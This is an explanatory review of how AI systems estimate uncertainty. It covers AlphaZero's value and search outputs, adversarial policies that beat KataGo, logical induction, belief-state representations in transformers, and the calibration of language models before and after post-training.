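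Here π is the share of search tries given to each move, and the sum runs over the moves. The last term, with its small constant k, discourages large weights. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2, the first term is 0.64 after a win and 1.44 after a loss.

Squared error is lowest at the mean, so the ideal v is the average result of AlphaZero's games against itself from that position. This average can take any value from −1 to 1, while the result under best play can only be −1, 0 or 1. The move probabilities predict how the search will divide its tries among the moves. Both outputs predict the result of a long calculation in a small fraction of the time it would take.

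Because a position's value is an average, a value of 0.3 could mean 30% wins and 70% draws, or 65% wins and 35% losses. A player who needs only a draw should prefer the first, and a player who must win should prefer the second. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, can distinguish the two because it can output separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

### Three steps of the search

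Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The program adds the new value to a running average for every move along the way, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. Silver and colleagues explain that the search favors moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few tries so far. The usual formula, known as PUCT, is

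Score = Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried moves.

Suppose the search has run 16 simulations from a position with three moves, and c is 1. The search always tries the highest-scoring move next.

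| Move | p | Tries so far | Average value | Score, 17th simulation | Score, 18th | Score, 19th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.454 | **0.459** | 0.412 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.20 | **0.500** | 0.297 | 0.305 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.400 | 0.412 | **0.424** |

The 17th simulation tries B, although A has the higher average, because the search has tried B only three times. If the new position has a value of −0.40 for the player choosing the move, B's average falls to 0.05. The 18th simulation tries A. If the value is −0.22, A's average falls to 0.26. The 19th tries C, the move with the lowest average, because its bonus has been growing while the search tried other moves. If the value this time is 0.60, C's average rises to 0.30 and its score to 0.591, so the search tries it again.

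In a match, AlphaZero plays the move that the search has tried most often.

### Which numbers act as uncertainty estimates

The number of tries works like a sample size, and the bonus works like an allowance for error. Together they direct the search toward moves it has not examined enough, much as the bandit players explored a less-tried arm. But the bonus does not measure how uncertain a move's value is. A move whose simulations all returned 0.2 gets the same bonus as one whose simulations ranged from −0.6 to 1, if the network gave both the same probability and the search tried them equally often.

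The move probabilities obey the axioms of probability, but they describe how the search will divide its tries among moves, so a probability of 0.5 does not mean that a move has a 50% chance of being best. The value v is not a posterior either, because the program has no list of hypotheses about the position and no likelihoods to update them with.

Averaging also protects the program from some of the network's errors without estimating them. Suppose ten moves all lead to positions worth exactly 0, but the network's errors on them range from −0.3 to 0.3 and average zero. A search that takes the best of the ten values gives 0.3, while one that averages them gives 0. Silver and colleagues suggest this is one reason AlphaZero's search suits neural networks better than the conventional method, which passes the largest errors up the tree. Averaging doesn't help if the network misjudges all ten positions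 in the same way, because the errors don't cancel.

### Evidence on calibration

In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion conventional engine, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. These results are strong evidence that AlphaZero chooses good moves but very weak evidence that its values are calibrated, because halving every value in the search, along with the constant c, would leave every choice the same while making the expected results wrong by a factor of two.

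Resignation rules give a more direct check on win estimates. AlphaZero resigned match games once its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%. When DeepMind trained its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, it disabled resignation in a tenth of the self-play games, then set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resigned games would have been winnable. This tests only low estimates, and only in self-play.

Stockfish can now report win, draw and loss probabilities too, using a formula that its developers fitted to the results of its own games. The probabilities should therefore be roughly right on average for similar games, but they may not be for positions that the engine's own games rarely reach.

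### Confident losses to weak opponents

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested such positions in Go using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, with about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The second program was weak enough to lose to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering games toward positions in which KataGo's stones formed a large ring, which KataGo then failed to protect.

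| KataGo's simulations per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helped, but it could not fully make up for a mistake that the network repeated throughout the search tree.

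In games it went on to lose, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the opponent captured the ring. A wrong forecast made at 99% confidence has a log loss of 4.6, compared with 0.69 at 50%. The opponent's own network, which had trained on games of this kind, made less confident predictions that changed more slowly. This suggests that KataGo's certainty came from its training rather than from the positions.

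The researchers also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, only one of which contained a closed ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of them differed sharply at layer 26, so the network did respond to the ring internally. However, that response may be part of the faulty calculation, and the comparison does not show that the response could serve as a warning.

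Other Go programs had the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help. People had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

### Attempts to repair the programs

The researchers' first successful opponent had used a different weakness, which made KataGo, when it played without search, end games too early. A hard-coded rule stopped this, and that opponent lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. But a new opponent that the researchers trained against the repaired program found the ring weakness.

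In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring strategy was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. After further training against the repaired networks, the opponent won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

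Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two further repairs. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a transformer.

| Repair | KataGo's simulations per move | Win rate of an opponent trained against it |
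|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More than twice as much such training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Positions from two newer attacks added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |

The transformer also lost to ring attacks. The win rates do not form a trend, because the opponents had different amounts of training. But every repair worked against the attacks used in training and failed against new ones. The opponent that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds had used less than 5% as much computation as the program it beat. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that differed in size and in the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues note that people find all of them about equally easy to defend against, while KataGo seemed to learn each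 variation separately.

The researchers consider self-play a likely cause, since the transformer failed too. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spot, so neither side exploits the mistake. KataGo's 99% could be an accurate forecast for games against itself. Playing a different opponent changed how those positions turned out, just as refilling the coin drawer changed the chance of heads.

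A calibration test on ordinary games would barely detect rare positions that a network badly misjudges. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of the time when it estimates a 99% chance of winning, except in one such position in 10,000, where it always loses. Its win rate at that estimate falls only to 98.99%, but an opponent who can seek out the exceptions will meet them in every game. Far from its training data, a network still outputs a value, and that value doesn't show whether it is based on millions of similar positions or is a guess.

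### A market in unproved statements

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked for a general theory of such judgments in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Someone unsure about a chess position considers both "White can force a win" and "White cannot force a win", although the rules of chess make one of these impossible. The theory would have to specify which impossible possibilities a reasoner with limited computation may consider, and what prior probability each should get. One attractive prior already existed, but other researchers had proved that no program could even approximate it.

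Two years later, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction as a partial answer. Their program gives every statement in a formal language a price between $0 and $1 and revises the prices each day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slower process keeps proving theorems.

The classic betting argument for probability is too strict here, because a bettor can win money for certain from someone just by knowing a logical fact that the other person has not worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limit the computing time of the bettors, whom they call traders. Computing a trader's strategy for day n must take no more steps than some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit, judged at each point by what the slower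 process has proved so far. A market that no such trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents on each share once the proof appears, so the market fails the test. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose "White can force a win" costs 20 cents and "Black can force at least a draw" costs 30 cents. Exactly one of them is true, so ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are certain to be worth $10.

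Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into a single trader, with limits on how much each can lose. It then searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n. The combined trader's total gains never exceed $1, so neither it nor any trader on the list exploits the market.

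### Guarantees in the limit

Several guarantees follow from the trading criterion:

- The price of every statement settles down, and the final prices obey the axioms of probability. Provable statements end at $1 and disprovable ones at $0.
- The market learns patterns before it can check them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes rapidly longer to run on larger inputs. After some point, the market gives a price near $1 to the claim that the nth output is one of these numbers by day n, however long the calculation itself would take.
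- If no fast method can predict certain distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents while the digit remains uncalculated.
- Among statements priced near 80 cents, about 80% are true in the long run, provided that this frequency settles down.

The last condition matters because true statements can come in long runs. If a billion related statements all depend on one unpredictable digit, 50 cents is a reasonable price for each, even though they are either all true or all false.

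The first guarantee is weak for a single chess position, because a program that gave 50% until it had solved the game by brute force would also end at the right answer. Learning patterns early is more useful, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove it only for infinite series of statements, such as claims about positions on larger and larger boards. They also show that no program can calculate in general how long a provable statement will take to reach a price near $1, because such a program could be used to determine which statements are provable, which is known to be impossible.

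The trading criterion does describe KataGo's failure. Someone who recognized the ring strategy could have bet against the program at its own odds, paying about a cent for a chance at a dollar, and won most of the time. In a logical inductor, a simple betting strategy like this must eventually stop making money, though the theory sets no time limit. KataGo's training had no comparable requirement to remove such errors.

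The construction also does not choose which questions should get more computation, whereas AlphaZero's search makes that choice at every simulation. Nothing guarantees that these choices are good, but AlphaZero can make them in time to play a move.

### Which came first

Claude Shannon described computer chess in terms of game trees in 1950, long before the programs discussed here. The theory of logical uncertainty is more recent. Soares and Fallenstein stated the problem in 2014 and argued that safety-critical systems need theoretical understanding first, though they acknowledged that practice has often come before theory. DeepMind published its account of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, in January 2016. *Logical Induction* appeared that September, and AlphaZero, which did not use its methods, followed in December 2017.

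No deployed system appears to have used logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and called their running time "abysmal". They hoped the theory would be useful in the way Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction has been. No computer can run Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but many practical methods share its basic idea of combining predictors and giving more weight to those that have been accurate.

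## Small transformers whose correct beliefs can be computed

Researchers can compute the correct beliefs for a transformer if they train it on sequences from a small random process they define themselves. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities an ideal observer would assign at each step. They can then compare the network's outputs and activations with those probabilities, without having to measure how often its predictions come true. The same comparison isn't possible for KataGo, because nobody can compute what its estimate for a Go position should have been.

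### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

Many of these experiments use a hidden Markov model. It consists of a few hidden states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probabilities of emitting each symbol along the way. An observer sees only the symbols.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with 90% probability or moves to each of the other two with 5% probability, then emits a letter. State 1 emits A 85% of the time and B and C 7.5% of the time each. State 2 favors B in the same way, and state 3 favors C.

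The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. If η(s) is the current probability of state s and the next letter is x, the new probability of state s′ is

η′(s′) = (Σ η(s) × P(x, s′ | s)) / P(x)

The sum is over the states s, P(x, s′ | s) is the probability that the process moves from s to s′ and emits x, and P(x) is the overall probability of the letter x.

Suppose all three states are equally likely at first and the observer sees an A. State 1 becomes 85% likely, and the other two 7.5% each. If the next letter is B, the observer adjusts these probabilities for a possible move between states, multiplies each by the chance that its state emits a B, and divides the results by their total, 0.1632.

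| Hidden state | Belief after A | After a possible move | Chance of emitting B | Product | Belief after A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.7725 | 0.075 | 0.0579 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.1138 | 0.850 | 0.0967 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.1138 | 0.075 | 0.0085 | 0.052 |

State 2 is now the most likely, but the earlier A still counts in favor of state 1. A second A instead of the B would have raised the probability of state 1 to 97%. The Kalman filter alternates between the same two steps, prediction and correction, for quantities that vary continuously.

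Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller one, shifted toward one corner. Repeating this with three letters produces copies within copies, so the belief states an observer can reach form a fractal.

### Reading belief states from activations

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences. The training data contained only letters. They recorded the final residual stream for every possible input and fitted a linear probe to predict the three numbers of the correct belief state from the 64 numbers in the stream. The probe's outputs formed the fractal when plotted.

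They ran several checks to rule out an artifact of the fitting. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. They also shuffled the belief states, pairing each input with another input's belief. A probe fitted to these pairs mapped every input to the center of the triangle, because the shuffling had removed the relationship between inputs and beliefs.

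Mess3 is a weak test in one respect, because the belief state and the next-letter probabilities determine each other. For example, the chance of an A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1. Any network that predicts the letters well must therefore carry the belief state to its output in some form.

In a process called Random–Random–XOR, an observer has to remember a bit that doesn't help with its next prediction. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. For an observer that knows where each group of three starts, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. If the observer forgot the first bit, it would predict the second just as well but could not predict the third.

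This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-bit probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the belief states that the probe recovered from the activations. Distances between the correct belief states explained 95% of the variation in these distances, while distances between next-bit probabilities explained 31%. The probe was fitted to belief states, which favored them in this comparison. But it could not have separated beliefs with the same next-bit probabilities unless the activations contained information that distinguished them.

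No single layer contained the whole belief state for this process, and the probe could recover it only from the activations of all layers together. The probe's error fell as the network's predictions improved, so training contributed to this result, although having more activations also makes it easier for a probe to fit.

Shai and colleagues argue that training rewards a network for keeping distinctions that will affect later predictions. This argument is strong for a recurrent network, which can access earlier tokens only through its memory, and weaker for a transformer, which can look back at them directly. Good prediction also doesn't require a linear code. For example, a transformer with hand-set weights predicts Random–Random–XOR perfectly, but its activations do not represent the belief states linearly.

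In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found that LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, also learn the Mess3 fractal. Probes on untrained networks had much larger errors. They also trained networks on processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. The mathematics of a single quantum bit describes one of these processes compactly, and the trained networks' activations matched that description, although the networks ran on ordinary computers. Networks therefore seem to learn whatever compact summary of the past predicts the future, and this summary need not be a list of probabilities for hidden states.

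### Tasks with too many possibilities to memorize

A network trained on only one process can store that process's probabilities in its weights. Agarwal and colleagues instead generated a new problem for every sequence, so the network had to work out the answer from the sequence itself.

In their pairing task, a hidden rule assigns each of 20 inputs a different output. The network sees one pair after another and must predict the output for each new input. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such rules, too many to memorize. After ten pairs, ten outputs remain, each with a probability of 10%, so the correct prediction has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The researchers compared the correct entropy with the entropy of the network's prediction at every position. A transformer with 2.67 million weights was off by 0.003 bits on average.

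In another task, each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols, and a header gave that model's probabilities. The average entropy error was 0.000075 bits for sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. It rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 at 50, with no jump after the 20th symbol. This suggests that the network learned a repeatable updating procedure rather than a separate solution for each position.

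Agarwal and colleagues treat matching entropy as proof of correct Bayesian inference, but a network that gives 90% to the wrong state can have the same entropy as one that gives 90% to the right state. For the pairing task, they also compared the full distributions and found less than 3% of the probability in the wrong place. But on this task, a network can give the exact Bayesian answer without representing any of the possible rules, if it never repeats an output and gives the remaining ones equal probability.

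### The training target of the hidden Markov network

Agarwal and colleagues say in one passage that the hidden Markov network learned to predict the next symbol, and in another that it learned to predict the posterior over the hidden states. The difference matters because networks trained only on symbols, like those of Shai and colleagues, have to discover the hidden states.

The reported errors make sense only if the network predicted hidden states. They measure the gap between the entropy of the network's output and the entropy of the belief state. A correct prediction of the next symbol generally has a different entropy from the belief state. In Mess3, after two As, the belief state has an entropy of 0.20 bits, while the correct prediction of the next letter has an entropy of 1.05 bits. A network that predicted symbols would almost never match the belief state's entropy to within 0.0001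 bits.

The description doesn't specify whether the network was given the actual hidden state at each step or the full posterior during training. If it was given the state, it still had to learn the probabilities from right answers alone, as Orhan and Ma's networks did. If it was given the posterior, it was trained on the same kind of numbers it was tested on, and the result would show that a transformer can learn to carry out Bayes' rule on new problems when trained on worked answers. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that predicting symbols leads a network to track hidden states. The pairing task avoids this problem because its training target was the ordinary output.

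### Which architectures fail

The researchers trained three other kinds of network on the same tasks. They also added a recall task, in which a network sees a list of paired symbols and must find the partner of one of them.

| Network | Pairing task, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov task, entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
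| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP layers only | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

Mamba is a newer recurrent design in which the input controls how the memory changes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the LSTM could accumulate evidence about something fixed, such as which outputs remain, but did not learn to update beliefs about something that keeps changing. They add that other training settings might narrow the gaps.

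The comparison has two weaknesses. The transformer's hidden Markov error is about 650 times the 0.000075 bits reported elsewhere in the paper. The researchers say the comparison used a smaller model, but the two sizes they give are nearly equal, at 2.7 million and 2.68 million weights. Because the difference in error is so large and unexplained, Mamba's lead over the transformer means little. The researchers also describe the MLP's input inconsistently, once as the whole sequence so far and once as each position separately, and a network that sees only one position could not succeed.

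The LSTM failed on a different task from the one in which Riechers and colleagues found belief states in LSTMs. Each of their networks learned a single process and could build the update rule into its weights, whereas this LSTM had to read a new rule from the header of every sequence.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this is implicit Bayesian inference. They showed that a transformer trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models learns to infer which concept lies behind the examples it sees (as recounted in Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*). On this view, the examples in a prompt are evidence about which of many possible sources produced the text,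 like the tosses of a coin from the drawer.

Other researchers showed that simplified attention layers can carry out a step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure for networks, on the examples in a prompt. This is compatible with the Bayesian account, because Bayes' rule defines the best prediction and gradient descent is one way to approximate it. But a model that improves with more examples is not necessarily following Bayes' rule, and testing whether it does requires a task with a known posterior.

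Dalal and colleagues built such a test for a harder problem, in which the network must infer both the kind of rule and the rule itself. In one version, a program chooses with equal probability between two kinds of rule for the numbers 0 to 15. One kind adds a constant, wrapping around after 15, and the other pairs inputs with outputs arbitrarily. Suppose the first two examples are 3 → 8 and 10 → 15. The first is equally likely under both kinds. The second is then certain if the rule adds a constant and has a probability of 1 in 15 if the pairing is arbitrary, so the probability that the rule is addition is 15/16, or 93.8%. A third example that also adds 5 raises this to 99.5%.

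The network never states this probability. The researchers calculate it from the probability that the network gives to the output that addition predicts.

### Failure with relabeled symbols

In another version, the special rules swap numbers in pairs, so that if 3 maps to 9, then 9 maps to 3. A network can recognize a swap by finding an earlier pair and reversing it, whatever the symbols mean, but adding and multiplying depend on the numbers the symbols stand for. Dalal and colleagues tested each kind of rule with ordinary numbers and with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence. For the addition task, a header gave the order of the symbols.

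| Special rule | Entropy error with ordinary numbers (bits) | Entropy error with symbols relabeled in every sequence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Add a constant | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiply by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |

Relabeling made no difference to swaps but caused complete failure on arithmetic. Making the network 112 times larger, with 316 million weights, reduced the error for addition only from 1.28 to 1.17 bits. With one fixed relabeling for all sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits, so unfamiliar symbols were not the obstacle. Reading the header was not the obstacle either, because a network trained only to translate symbols back into numbers was always right. A network that had to translate and then add was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

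Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the symbols are called. The networks had therefore learned to handle uncertainty about particular patterns, rather than learning a general method they could apply to any hypothesis described in the input.

Even with ordinary numbers, the networks could not recognize rules that multiply by one constant and add another. The error was 1.11 bits, and a network nine times larger did no better. Dalal and colleagues did not try the gradual training schedule that had helped with addition, so the failure may be due to the training rather than to a limit of transformers.

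They also gave the swap task to five commercial language models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' entropy fell as examples accumulated, but GPT-4o missed the correct value by 0.60 bits, about 55 times the small transformer's error. Entropy alone is again misleading, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a smaller entropy error, 0.55 bits, but its implied probability that the rule was a swap was off by 0.50 on average.

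The researchers call the 55-fold gap "directional rather than exact". OpenAI's interface gave them only the five most likely tokens, and they had to estimate probabilities for Claude and Gemini from 20 samples. The small transformer had also trained on this exact task, while the prompt told the language models only that each number had a different partner. The prompt gave no reason to assume in advance that swaps were 50% likely, so some of the gap may come from a different prior rather than poor updating. Newer models have since replaced all five.

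When the researchers asked three of the models to reason step by step, their final answers were right only 6% to 9% of the time, close to guessing. Without that reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely answer was right 21.4% of the time. The comparison used a single prompt template, but it suggests that the written reasoning did not reflect a pattern that affected the model's token probabilities.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary-looking text

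No one can compute correct beliefs about the hidden states behind ordinary English, because no one has a list of those states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) got around this by adding a hidden variable to English text. Google's Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a program nudged its activations in one of eight directions at every token. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. The eight directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the program kept the same direction with 95% probability and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbors.

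The text still looked ordinary. But Jerpelea knew the rule for the nudges and could compute how each one changed Gemma's token probabilities. That was enough to work out the exact belief state of an ideal observer at every token.

Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million weights from scratch on the text alone and fitted a linear probe to its activations. At the best layer, the probe predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The probe's top-ranked state was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

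To test how much of this depended on knowing the ring, Jerpelea trained a control transformer on text with the same eight nudges, except that each switch could lead to any of the other seven. On the original documents, the control's R² was 0.41 and its accuracy was about 52%. The main network's R² was 0.08 higher, and only that difference is evidence that it had learned which states follow which. The two networks did equally well before the first switch in each document, when knowledge of the ring cannot help.

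However, the control's 0.41 can't simply be subtracted as a baseline, because identifying the current nudge usually means combining evidence from many tokens, which is already part of tracking a belief state. Each token carries only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the nudge, while the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69.

The experiment shows that a transformer can pick up a weak hidden variable among the other patterns of written text. The natural variables of English, such as a writer's mood or purpose, may not behave like a ring of eight states.

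### Belief states in pretrained language models

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model already trained on ordinary text. They gave it lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Varying the mean moved the model's activations along one smooth curve, and varying the standard deviation moved them along another.

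They also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predictions soon centered on the new mean, but they widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. An observer unsure whether the old pattern still held would also widen its predictions. However, a wide prediction can reflect either noisy numbers or doubt about their mean, and the experiment does not fully separate the two.

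Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma 2 9B for belief states without choosing the hidden variable in advance. Levinson grouped features from a sparse autoencoder and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or tetrahedron. The search produced 13 candidates. The corners of one seemed to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person.

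A group of features can fill a triangle without representing a mixture of possibilities if each feature is active in a different kind of text. Levinson therefore tested whether a position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed on at least one set of examples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

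The test rules out some false positives, but any quantity that needs more than one number to describe could pass, even if it is not a probability. The group for grammatical person passed only near the corners of the triangle. In the interior, where a belief state would represent real doubt between possibilities, the best single feature predicted better. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says confirming them would require text with reliable labels for the hidden variable.

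### What later computation uses

Most of these experiments show that a probe can decode something like a belief state from activations. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether their networks use it to perform Bayesian updates, and Jerpelea ran no causal experiments.

Agarwal and colleagues removed parts of their networks. In the pairing task, removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold. In the hidden Markov task, they trained a version without attention in the top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits on sequences of 20 symbols but 1.79 bits on sequences of 50. For comparison, the most uncertain belief possible has an entropy of 2.32 bits. These tests identify parts that the calculation needs, but they don't show what information passes between them.

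Editing a representation is more informative. Sarfati and colleagues took activations from lists with a mean of 300 and edited them to try to shift the model's predicted mean to 500. Moving in a straight line toward the activations for 700 made the prediction much too wide. Moving along the curve they had found kept the standard deviation close to 100. The curve therefore describes how activations control the output. But they made these edits in the last layer, just before the model converts activations into token probabilities, so the experiment does not show that earlier steps use the belief.

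Levinson pushed Gemma's activations toward different corners of each triangle and had another model judge whether the text changed as expected. The group for grammatical person scored highest, at 0.419, but one of the random groups scored 0.358.

The clearest evidence that models use the states they represent comes from *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), which tested models on tasks that require tracking a state through a series of moves. The experimenters wrote a new value into the residual stream at the token that recorded the current state, and the model applied the next move to that value. For example, if the task was to keep a running total, writing in a 4 before a move of +2 would produce a 6. Later layers had therefore read the new value and updated it according to the rules. However, the value represented a single definite state rather than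 probabilities over several states.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* also gives a reason for caution about steering. Some edits that switched a model to a different task were tens of times larger than the natural difference in activations between prompts for the two conditions. Transplanting the natural activations at the same place had almost no effect. So a large edit can change behavior without reproducing anything the model normally does, although the natural signal may also be spread over other places.

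*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a benchmark that uses hidden Markov models with known answers to test both whether internal states can be read from a network and whether the network uses them. A proposed set of states must predict the transitions between them in new data, and switching the network from one state to another must change its predictions in the expected way.

A similar test could use the belief states themselves. Suppose a researcher gives a network two As from Mess3, replaces its activations with those for A followed by B, and then gives it another B. If the network updates the substituted belief, the probability of state 2 should rise to 93%, compared with 42% without the replacement. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a transformer can recompute the belief from the original letters.

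## How well language models know when their answers are right

Nobody can compute the correct beliefs for a chatbot that answers questions about history or medicine, so researchers compare its confidence with how often it is right. They can measure that confidence by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer (token probabilities), by asking the model how sure it is (verbal confidence), or by training a probe to estimate the chance of a right answer from the model's activations.

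These signals can disagree. A model may give "Canberra" a probability of 60% and then write that it is 95% sure. The 95% is also generated text, and nothing in how a model generates text forces it to match the 60%.

### Calibration before post-training

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, produced well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They also asked models whether their own answers were true, and measured confidence by the probability of the word "True".

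OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that post-training can worsen this calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the calibration error rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after reinforcement learning (reprinted in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

Calibration is easy to test on multiple-choice questions because one token contains the whole answer. For open questions, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025). If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. The small models got fewer questions right than the large ones but were about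 as well calibrated.

### Why predicting text favors calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this result by linking calibration to log loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. If it lowered the probability of its top answer to 60% on those questions and scaled up the alternatives, its average log loss would fall by 0.023. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind can reduce its loss.

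The second step is to assume that training finds any correction that is easy for the network to learn. The network can still lack knowledge of many facts, because the correction only adjusts its confidence.

The third step is that a correction is easy only if the model can already estimate which answer it will end up giving. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, it has to adjust the probabilities of its first token. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by adding a small set of trainable weights to several Qwen2.5 models and training those weights to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated.

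The paper proves the first step in full but only weaker versions of the other two. The argument also works only if training removes errors in confidence on each type of question separately, because a model that was overconfident about trivia and underconfident about cooking could be calibrated on average and still fail a calibration test on trivia.

The third step implies that written reasoning can make a model miscalibrated, because the model does not have its final answer until it has worked through the problem. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned about grade-school mathematics, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself was not the cause.

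### Why post-training can damage it

Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. A model minimizes log loss by giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it is instead trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, answering in those proportions earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 on average, while always giving the likelier answer earns 0.60. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model toward giving the likelier answer every time. If its confidence is measured by how often it repeats an answer, it will then appear 100% confident in an answer that has only a 60% chance of being right.

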